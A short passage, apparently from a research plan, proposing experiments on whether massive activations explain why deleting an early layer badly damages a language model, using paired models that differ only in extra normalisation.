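They would repeat this on ordinary prose, arithmetic and code, because a direction that is harmless in one may matter in another. To test whether massive activations explain why deleting an early layer does so much damage, they could also train pairs of models that differ only in the extra normalisation that suppresses these activations. If deleting the layer then does little damage, the activations were responsible, but if the damage is still severe, the model needs something else that the layer computes.
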